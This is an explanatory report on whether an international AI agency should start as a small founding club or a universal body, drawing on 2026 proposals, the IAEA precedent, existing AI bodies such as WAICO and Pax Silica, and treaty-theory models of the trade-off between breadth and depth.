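# Who should belong to an international AI agency: a founding club or a universal body

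## What an international AI agency is and what membership decides

An international AI agency is a proposed organization of governments that would oversee frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. States would create it by treaty, pay for it and send delegates to govern it, much as they do for the World Health Organization. No global body yet has authority over the companies that build these systems.

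Proposals differ a good deal on what the agency would do. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), by two academics who worked with the UN's advisory body on AI, describes a fairly modest one. It would maintain a shared base of evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments learn to regulate, and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Other proposals add inspectors, who would find a training run harder to inspect than an enrichment plant they can walk through, because it happens inside a data center with little to see from outside. The most ambitious version of the agency could order developers to slow down.

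The usual model for an international AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has promoted civilian nuclear technology since 1957 and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a pact against the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, and 191 states have joined it, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The IAEA is legally separate from the treaty and not a party to it, but the treaty requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude an inspection agreement with the agency. People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" often want both the inspectors and the prohibition, but the two need not have the same members. India, for example, helped prepare the IAEA's launch but has never joined the NPT.

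### OpenAI's proposals of May to July 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, floated an international body four times in seven weeks, and the likely membership shifted along the way.

On May 13, 2026, hours before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, spoke to reporters in Washington. He backed a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), though his quoted words were that countries including China could "potentially participate." He compared the body to the IAEA and suggested it could be built by linking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's model-testing office, with the AI safety institutes that other governments are creating. White House officials had previously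 indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

In *Built for broad benefit*, a memo dated June 8, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), called for an international organization to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. They wrote that it should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed." The proposal takes up one paragraph of the memo, which is mostly about OpenAI's own plans.

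Nine days later, G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives in Évian, France. Lehane told reporters afterward that participants were coming to agree on a forum for "the different democratic countries" to work toward standards, and that he hoped the standards would help secure continued access to frontier models. Access was a concern because the Trump administration had shut off foreign access to two Anthropic models the week before, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

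Then, in a July 1 article in the Financial Times, Altman proposed a forum, again under US leadership, that would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). He modeled it on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA. He added that citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules, and that labs should not (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026).

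None of the four statements specifies whether a country such as Kenya or Indonesia could join the agency, on what terms, or with what voting rights.

### How a state joins

Any recognized state that accepts the treaty may join a universal body. A club is more selective. An open club admits any state that meets published conditions, while a closed club admits states only by invitation, so a state could meet every written rule and still not be admitted. A founding club is a small group of states that writes the rules and starts the agency before others join. It may later open to every state or keep its membership restricted.

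The legal steps are the same in each case, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines them. Suppose Kenya helps negotiate a treaty that creates an AI agency, and its delegate signs. If the treaty calls for ratification, signing does not yet bind Kenya to the rules, but Kenya must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The government then seeks any approval it needs at home and passes the necessary laws. It then ratifies the treaty by giving a formal document to the depositary (the government or organization that keeps the treaty's papers), and so consents to be bound.

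Even then, the treaty may not take effect for years. It enters into force typically after a fixed number of states have ratified it, and negotiators sometimes require that particular states be among them. It then binds only the states that have consented to it.

Suppose Tanzania took no part and never signed. It can still join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification and usually happens after the treaty enters into force. Accession is not a right, and the negotiators may offer it to all states or only to a limited number. If the treaty doesn't mention accession, the rule in the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* is that Tanzania can accede only when all the parties agree, so any existing member can veto a newcomer.

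Governments can also create a body without a treaty. The G7 launched the Financial Action Task Force, which writes standards against money laundering, by political agreement, and a "forum" of the kind Altman describes could start the same way. This avoids years of ratification, but participants have no treaty obligation to comply, so any pressure to follow the standards must come from another source.

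### Four decisions that people run together

People who call for an "inclusive" agency may mean inclusive in who drafts the text, who must ratify it before it takes effect, who may join later, or who sits on the governing council. The founders can be generous on one of these and strict on another. The Statute of the IAEA, for example, has a different rule for each.

An international conference agreed on the Statute in 1956. A Preparatory Commission of 18 states then drafted the working arrangements, including the rules of procedure, the first budget and staffing plans. The Statute's annex names twelve of the 18, among them the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Brazil, and the conference chose the other six.

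The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency needed 18 ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from these five countries: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. No single country on the list could therefore block the agency, and it could legally have opened without either superpower.

Joining the IAEA was easier at first. Any member of the UN or its specialized agencies could become an initial member by signing its statute within 90 days and ratifying it. A later applicant needs a recommendation from the Board of Governors and the approval of the General Conference, and both must find it "able and willing" to carry out the obligations of membership. By the definitions above, the IAEA is therefore not strictly universal, but closer to an open club that votes on applicants.

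Every member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has one vote in the General Conference, but the Board carries out the agency's functions. Each outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, and if those ten leave out any of the agency's eight regions, it adds the most advanced member from each missing region. The Conference elects 22 more, mostly by regional quota. A technically advanced state can therefore count on a seat, while a less advanced one must wait to be elected and, in most of the elected seats, step down after one term.

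OpenAI's statements cover much less of this ground.

| Statement | Who drafts | Who must ratify | Who may join later | Who governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, May 13 | The United States leads; national safety institutes are a possible base | Open | China and others, "potentially"; no conditions | The United States leads; no council |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 8 | Open | Open | Open | Open |
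| Lehane, June 17 | Democratic countries | Open | Open | Open |
| Altman, July 1 | The United States leads; elected representatives, not labs, make rules | Open | No rule of admission; access to the technology for those who follow the rules | Governments, independent experts and others; no seats or votes |

The ratification column is blank in every row, but ratification rules determine whether one government can keep the agency from starting. If the treaty required ratification by both the United States and China, either could block the agency by refusing to ratify.

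Altman's July phrase is harder to classify. He attached the condition to receiving the technology, although the phrase can sound like a description of an open club, which admits any state that follows the published rules. A state could receive frontier models in return for good behavior but have no say over what counts as good behavior, which would make it a rule-taker. He also did not specify who would judge compliance. If Washington did, the club might be closed in practice even if its charter looked open. China's place is just as unclear. Lehane included it in May, his June phrase seems to leave it out, and Altman's July wording fits either reading. Lehane (2026) returned in September to shared international standards on when development should slow or stop in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, again with no membership rule.

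### How the job affects the membership

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, came closer to specifying a minimum membership in June 2026, although it was writing about companies. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Otherwise, the slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up. Favaro and Clark wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could inherit the lead. The parties would also need to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

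One lab could pause on its own, but Favaro and Clark thought this would mostly change which lab leads. Semafor reported that in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind took a similar view, that a slower pace would be safer but neither company could slow down alone.

Labs cannot ratify treaties, so in practice these conditions fall on the governments with jurisdiction over them. For a slowdown, the few states with frontier labs on their territory matter most at the start. A hundred more members would add legitimacy but would do little to sustain the slowdown. Wider membership matters more for an agency that helps governments regulate AI or shares its benefits, because such an agency fails to serve any state that is absent.

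### The dispute

Supporters of a founding club can point to how concentrated computing power is. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%. That leaves about a tenth for the other 191 members of the UN. A rule would therefore cover most of that hardware if only those two governments accepted it, and very little without them. Each additional government involved in drafting can also delay or weaken the text, while AI models improve in months. Favaro and Clark pointed out that the verification systems for earlier arms treaties took decades to build, and they do not think the world has that long this time.

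Small groups have also written rules that later bound outsiders. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, where noncompliance meant blacklisting in the financial markets. It argues mainly for enforceable standards with civil society participation, and only incidentally for a small membership. An AI club could also reward states that join and follow the rules by giving them access to frontier models.

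The argument for a universal body starts from the idea that the people affected by AI should have a say in its rules. Chesterman and Hall expect AI to reshape economies, schools, hospitals and political systems everywhere. They warn that most states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI and will import rules and tools they had no say in making. This argument is partly about fairness, but the choice of who drafts a treaty also affects what it covers. The organizers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A small group of rich AI states would plausibly write a safety treaty and leave capacity-building for later.

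A treaty binds only its members, and Lehane himself expects models from around the world, including open ones, to keep getting closer to today's frontier. As they do, restricted work can move to states outside the club, a problem known as leakage. Governments that had no part in making the rules have little reason to stop it, and they may also have another organization to join. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports the signing of the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. A day later, on July 17, Xi argued in Shanghai that no single nation should dominate AI, Fortune (2026) reported.

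Some people, such as Chesterman and Hall, draw on both positions. They value the UN process because every country has a seat, yet they write that the agency "need not begin as a universal treaty body," since waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. They would let a coalition of committed states start without waiting for the United States or China. People who accept that sequence disagree over how much the first members may decide before the rest join. At the IAEA, the 18 states of the Preparatory Commission designated members of the first Board before the General Conference first met.

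## Who may join the AI bodies that exist in 2026

Many international AI bodies already exist, although none is the global agency that OpenAI and others have proposed. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) sorted fifteen international AI bodies and documents by how they admit members. Most apply one of four tests for membership: sharing the members' values, having a certain capability, being in the right region, or simply being a state.

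### Tests of values, capability and region

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is the clearest case of a values test for membership. A group of mostly advanced economies founded it in 2020 and defined it around human rights and their shared democratic values. Guey and colleagues describe joining it as a declaration of political kinship. Since 2024 GPAI has operated within the OECD, an economic organization whose members are mostly rich democracies. Guey and colleagues place the OECD's own AI principles under capability. The line between capability and values is blurry here, because they also count those principles among the texts that tie AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

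The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, put the same idea into a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. In the preamble, which the Council of Europe's *Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială* gives in Romanian, the drafters recognized the value of extending cooperation to other states with the same values. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank, lists the non-European states Canada, Israel and Japan as signatories, along with Armenia, Georgia and Moldova. The EU ratified the treaty on May 15, 2026, but the register lists no date of entry into force for that ratification.

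The government testing offices that Lehane saw as a possible base for a global body also have a network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Guey and colleagues, who use the old name, class it with the bodies that screen members for their values and give it the narrowest membership of all fifteen. The new name suggests that technical work now matters more than shared political values. Kenya belonged from the start, so a government doesn't need a frontier lab on its territory to join.

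Regional arrangements are simpler. The African Union has an AI strategy, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN has an AI guide, and the EU has its AI Act. A state on another continent can't qualify for any of these by changing its policies.

### The United Nations

Every UN member may take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whatever its politics or technical ability. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue in August 2025, together with a scientific panel. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session, in Geneva, and a second will follow in New York in May 2027. The mandate then expires, according to participants in a Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize. Some of those participants thought Geneva had given governments of the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the discussions there abstract.

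No government belongs to the panel. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve for their expertise. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved them by an overwhelming vote in February 2026 over strong American objections. So a universal body can act against the wishes of the leading AI power, at least when appointing scientists. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the first report, saying this would politicize the evidence. The United States still took part in the Dialogue, sending a White House science adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

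Some bodies connected to the UN are not open to all states. The head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. It has about 44 seats, shared by heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. Rwanda, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Togo each have a seat, but most countries do not.

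### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said that any willing government could join and that the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. For a year, no country formally announced that it would join.

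On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that, besides China, the signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries. The Asian signatories included Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he told the conference the next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

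Eight more countries signed within about two weeks, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Dominica on July 30 and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on July 31. The South China Morning Post had counted 38 by mid-August, a figure that The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* repeats. The foreign ministry still gave 38 on November 9, so the early rush to sign seems to have stopped.

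The ministry now calls all 38 signatories "founding members," including the nine that signed after the ceremony. As with the IAEA's initial members, a state could become a founder without taking part in the drafting.

The agreement's terms for joining are known mainly from official summaries. The Xinhua report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) lists the agreement's contents as purposes, principles, functions, organizational structure, decision procedures and membership. It does not describe the organs, the voting rules or any test that an applicant must pass. It does report assurances to hesitant governments that joining does not affect a state's cooperation with third parties or put unnecessary limits on its own AI development. On those terms a state gives up little by joining, but it is hard to see how the organization could restrain a frontier developer.

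Most of WAICO's announced work is meant to spread AI. Its priorities are training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need AI tools with those that supply them, and supporting the UN's role. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists technical standards and open-source software.

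Experts disagree about how much of this is new. Veronika Blablová, writing in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO looks mostly like a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She notes that little is known about how it will function or who will fund it, and thinks it appeals to members because of the AI capabilities it might bring them. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 gives more weight to its role in shaping norms. He argues that an organization with open membership can still serve China, because training officials, convening governments and setting standards can gradually make China's approach seem normal without displacing any existing forum.

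Most of the 38 have signed the agreement but apparently not ratified it, so they may have committed themselves to rather little so far. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified it on November 6, 2026, in a one-sentence decision that Beijing Daily reprinted (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to ratify and that it welcomed more members, according to Yicai (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). He described the organization as still in preparation.

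### Pax Silica and the letter to American partners

The United States has its own group of partners, Pax Silica, which covers the supply chain for chips, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration. The Next Web lists seven founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Tanner and colleagues report that ten more partners joined at a Washington summit in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24, so another seven must have signed between the launch and the summit. By August there were 25. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

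Neither account mentions a written test for entry. Many of the members make chips or supply the companies that do, so capability may be the real criterion. El Salvador doesn't fit that explanation well, though, and readiness to side with Washington may matter as much. Members can also hope for practical benefits. The State Department has invited bids for US-funded projects, worth $1 million to $50 million each, to build a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals. The pilot will run in Panama's ports, and if it works, the system will expand to other Pax Silica economies.

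The June summit also produced a joint statement on AI opportunity, which favors a pro-growth approach. The United States and 34 other countries signed it. Countries can endorse the statement, but it has no organization for them to join. Its signatories were soon contacted in a dispute over membership.

In August, news outlets reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the signatories. On August 15, Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, described it as a warning that they could not also join China's rival framework. The Next Web reported that the draft warned against "duplicative initiatives" and included the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft did not name China or WAICO. The reports put the number of recipients at 35, although the United States is one of the 35 signatories.

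Some coverage implied that the letter had already been sent. ChinaTechNews headlined its article *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), but the text says only that the department was about to send the letter. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026), which relied on Reuters, described it on August 17 as an unsent draft. It is unclear whether Washington sent it later.

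The draft was aimed at cases like Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. According to ChinaTechNews, an American official argued that a country can't remain a credible partner in one bloc while taking part in the other. China answered that forcing countries to choose would hold back progress everywhere.

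If Washington insisted on this, Pax Silica members would have to stay out of the rival body to remain in good standing. China, by contrast, says WAICO members may work with whomever they like. Beijing gives up little by allowing this while it is the one recruiting, and a government such as Kazakhstan's can put off choosing until someone forces it to.

### A comparison of fifteen bodies

Guey and colleagues finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the signing, so the membership that followed is a test of their account. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. For each of the fifteen cases they judged from public documents how strongly the text emphasizes certain themes, and gave each theme 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculated an index:

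orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a text leans toward sovereignty and development, and a negative one means it leans toward rights and safety. The authors scored breadth separately, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. Arranged by entry rule, their results look like this:

| Entry rule | Bodies and documents, with orientation score | Breadth |
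|---|---|---|
| Shared values | GPAI −1.0; safety institutes network −1.0; G7 Hiroshima Process −1.5; Council of Europe convention −1.5 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Capability | OECD AI Principles −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Region | African Union strategy +1.5; ASEAN guide 0; EU AI Act −2.0 | 0.33 |
| Other clubs | BRICS statement +2.0; Seoul summit −0.5; Bletchley summit −1.0 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Any state | WAICO +2.0; China's 2023 AI initiative +1.5; UNESCO recommendation +1.0; UN Dialogue and panel 0 | 1.00 |

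All four bodies that screen members for values lean toward rights and safety, while none of the four open to any state does. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would combine open membership with an agenda of sovereignty and development, which no established organization does. Only China's 2023 initiative comes close, and it is a declaration with no organization attached. They expect WAICO to act less as a source of rival rules than as a caucus where developing countries agree on positions to take to larger forums.

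The broad pattern is believable, but the claim that WAICO stands alone depends heavily on how the index is built. Three themes add to the score and only two subtract from it, so a text that stressed all five equally would score +1 and appear to favor sovereignty and development. New organizations tend to describe themselves in broad language that mentions everything, and WAICO's founding statements were the only texts it had to score. The index uses every body's statement of purpose to reduce this problem, but that doesn't remove the tilt in the formula. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is open to all states, has the top mark for development and scores +1.0, half a point below China's 2023 initiative. Whether WAICO stands alone therefore depends on where one draws the line between +1.0 and +1.5.

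The choice of cases matters too. Guey and colleagues picked prominent examples from a field where an earlier inventory had counted more than a hundred institutions. They left out the ITU, which has universal membership and works on the digital divide, because they regard it as a technical agency rather than a general AI body. They did not test whether other people would assign the same scores, which they say should come next.

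One of their three predictions about WAICO was that its members would mostly be developing countries with little presence in Western-led bodies. The signatories fit this description, with a few exceptions such as Serbia and oil-rich Brunei. The prediction was fairly safe, since reports about which regions the invited states came from were already circulating when they made it.

They also predicted that the founding arrangements would impose no political condition on members. The official summaries mention none, and a list that includes both Brazil and Iran suggests that nobody applied one. The agreement's membership clause would be better evidence than any summary.

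The last prediction was that WAICO and GPAI would have few members in common. They have at least two: Brazil, which joined GPAI in 2020, and Serbia, which hosted GPAI's ministers in Belgrade in December 2024. Two out of 38 is still a small overlap, and the prediction included no threshold for failure. Georgia is a further complication because it signed both the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, a treaty for states that share certain values, and the WAICO agreement in 2026. WAICO apparently has no requirement that its members share values.

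WAICO's June score of 1 out of 5 for formal machinery would now be higher. On that scale, a body gets a point if it has a secretariat, another if its charter is public, and the other three for having its own budget, rules on voting and a clear membership. The July agreement covers decision procedures and membership, and The Next Web reports a secretariat in Shanghai. The 1.00 for breadth describes who may join, but the countries that have signed make up just under a fifth of the UN's members.

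## More members or stronger rules: the trade-off between breadth and depth

WAICO attracted 38 signatories in a few months with an agreement that apparently requires little of them. Many treaty scholars would have expected this, because they usually assume a trade-off between an agreement's breadth (the number of states in it) and its depth (how much it makes those states change their behavior).

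Broader membership tends to weaken a treaty's rules because states must consent to them. No state has to join, and where a group decides by consensus, the government that wants the least can hold out until the others weaken the text. The more governments take part, the more likely one of them will accept almost nothing. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) quotes a standard example. The states around the Mediterranean reached consensus on a pollution plan by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping and leaving out enforcement, and pollution then rose.

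### Why the order of entry matters

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued that an organization will end up with deeper rules if it starts with the states keenest to cooperate and admits the others in turn than if it starts with every state.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, disagrees with them but explains their reasoning clearly. Suppose eleven states pollute the same body of water, numbered from 1, which wants the strictest limit, to 11, which wants the loosest. Members choose a single limit for all of them by majority vote, so the middle member gets its way. If all eleven states belong, they adopt the limit that state 6 prefers. If only states 1 to 5 belong, they adopt state 3's limit, which is much stricter but covers fewer polluters.

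Downs and colleagues assumed a two-thirds majority, and under that rule the order of entry has a lasting effect. In a group of eleven states, numbered from most to least keen on a strict limit, any change needs eight votes. If all eleven start together with no limit, they can tighten it step by step to state 8's preferred level, beyond which only seven want to go. If the five keenest start alone, they need only four votes, so they can tighten it to state 4's preferred level. When the other six join, seven members want a looser limit, one short of the eight needed, so the limit stays at state 4's level instead of state 8's.

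This works only if the latecomers are willing to join on those terms. Gilligan points out that a state can refuse to sign a treaty it dislikes, whereas a district that loses a vote in a national legislature must still obey the law.

Trade agreements offer some support for a trade-off between breadth and depth. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, which both work by consensus. Both increased their members' trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect shrank as more countries joined until it was no longer statistically significant. Later members may have had less to gain, so growth itself may not be the cause. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off applies when a large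 group writes its first agreement, but they don't expect it in follow-up agreements.

### An invented example with four states

Suppose state A holds 50% of the world's compute (the computing power used to train and run AI), B holds 25%, C 15% and D 10%. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, A would accept safety rules up to 80, B up to 60 and C up to 45, while D would accept none. The agency adopts the strictest rules that all its members accept. A rough measure of what it achieves is the strictness of its rules times the share of the world's compute they cover.

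The measure should also allow for leakage to states outside the club. A simple way to do this is to multiply a second time by the share covered. A club with half the world's compute then loses half its effect, and one with nine-tenths loses a tenth.

| Members | Strictness | Compute covered | Effect without leakage | Effect with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| A and B | 60 | 75% | 45 | 33.75 |
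| A, B and C | 45 | 90% | 40.5 | 36.45 |
| All four | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The best club has two members without leakage and three with it. Adding C brings its compute under the rules and removes one place work could move to, which is enough to make up for the weaker rules. Leakage doesn't strengthen the case for a universal body, because including D still reduces the common rule to zero.

But the three-state club's advantage is small. If C would accept only 41 instead of 45, the three-state club would score about 33.2, and the two-state club would again be the better choice. To choose between them, the founders would need to know fairly precisely how much C would accept, and C has good reason to understate it during bargaining.

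### Why states stay outside

The example assumes that a state will join once the rules are mild enough. Barrett (1994) dropped that assumption in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Nobody can force a state to keep a treaty, so he looked for agreements that hold together without outside enforcement. An agreement is stable in this sense if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

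The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture organization, published a worked version based on an earlier paper of his. It has identical states that each decide how much pollution to cut:

net benefit = wQ − cq²/2

Here q is the state's cut, Q is the total cut by all states, w is each state's benefit from each unit of Q, and c sets how quickly costs rise. A state acting alone counts only its own benefit and cuts by w/c. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so each of k members cuts k times as much.

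Consider a state deciding whether to become member number k. If it joins, it has to cut more, which costs it an extra (k² − 1)w²/2c. In return the existing members cut more too, and the whole increase in cuts is worth 2(k − 1)w²/c to the newcomer. Joining pays, or at least costs nothing, when

2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

which simplifies to k ≤ 3. A fourth state does better outside, whatever the values of w and c and however many states there are.

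By the FAO's figures, ten states with w = 10 and c = 0.25 have total net benefits of 38,000 without an agreement, 57,200 with the stable agreement of three, and 200,000 if all ten cooperate. A fourth state would get 5,600 if it joined the agreement, but 6,200 if it stayed out and benefited from the three members' cuts.

The number three depends on the particular shape of the costs and benefits, and other shapes give anything from no members to every state. More generally, when many states share a problem, losing one member does the others little harm. They have little reason to respond severely, so a threat to do so, which might have kept the member in, isn't credible.

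*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a simpler model and reaches a bleaker result. Each state either restrains itself or doesn't. Restraint lowers a state's payoff by c, but each state that restrains itself adds d to the payoff of every restrained state, including its own. Members find restraint worthwhile only when there are more than c/d of them, and the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c/d.

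Suppose a state that restrains itself gives up 4 (c = 4), and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3 (d = 3). In a group of five, two states restrain themselves and the other three take advantage, although each would come out 11 ahead if all five took part. If c = 149 and d = 1, an agreement can hold 150 states together, but each gives up 149 to receive 150, a net gain of only 1. Large agreements are therefore stable mainly when they achieve little, and Barrett concluded that states cooperate least where they have most to gain.

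Some models allow for larger coalitions. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) shows that an efficient agreement among all states can hold if governments care about later years nearly as much as about this one. Governments that think a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive may not be that patient. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a small first coalition can grow large over time if its members cooperate only partially.

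### Making it costly to stay out

If states stay out because outsiders enjoy the benefits for free, an agency could penalize them for staying out. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) analyzes this approach for carbon emissions. It defines a club as a voluntary group that shares the costs of producing something useful to all its members. A club succeeds when there is a benefit to share, each member gains more than it contributes, members can exclude or penalize outsiders with little harm to themselves, and no member wants to leave.

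In his model, a country that considers only its own interests sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions. A country with a tenth of world output sets a tenth of the efficient price, since it ignores the harm to everyone else. Given countries' actual sizes, the average price is about 12% of the efficient level.

Members of the proposed club would instead adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A country joins when the trade losses it avoids and the tariff gains it shares exceed the net cost of cutting its emissions. Nordhaus estimated that if the United States faced a club of rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton and no tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. A 4% tariff would make joining better by $44.1 billion.

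Nordhaus then simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariffs from 0 to 10%, and let fifteen countries and regions decide whether to join. Without a tariff, none joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff captured nearly all. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring everyone in. With mid-range tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target, because so many countries preferred to pay the tariff.

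So a penalty lets a club have both breadth and depth, but only up to a point that depends on how much the penalty hurts. Countries also respond differently to a tariff. Canada joined in 88% of the 40 versions that had one, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. Countries with carbon-intensive economies found it harder to join.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allowed them to respond with trade taxes and calculated the highest carbon price the club could set and still get every country to join. If the EU and the United States founded the club, the limit was $53 a ton, which would cut global emissions by 18.6%. Adding China as a third founder raised the limit to $89 and the cut to 28%. A larger founding group can therefore have stricter rules, if the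 additional founder's market is big enough that exclusion would hurt outsiders.

Altman's July offer of technology to those who follow the rules contains the beginnings of such a club for AI. But withholding technology is less like imposing a tariff than it seems. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, so members are willing to carry out the threat. A country that withholds chips or models gives up sales, and its own companies will press it to stop. Withholding also does the most harm to states that depend on imported AI. States with their own frontier labs lose the least by staying out, though their absence matters most. Trade measures have worked elsewhere, and Barrett credited the ozone treaty's limits on trade with non-members for deterring free riders.

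### Different duties for different members

Nordhaus would excuse poor countries from the carbon price until they reached middle income. Gilligan takes this flexibility much further, and thinks the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from assuming that all members must follow the same rule. Suppose two states want a clean sea and a third cares little. If each state can have its own limit, admitting the third gives the first two no reason to pollute more, because the third wants to keep its own pollution but gains nothing from theirs.

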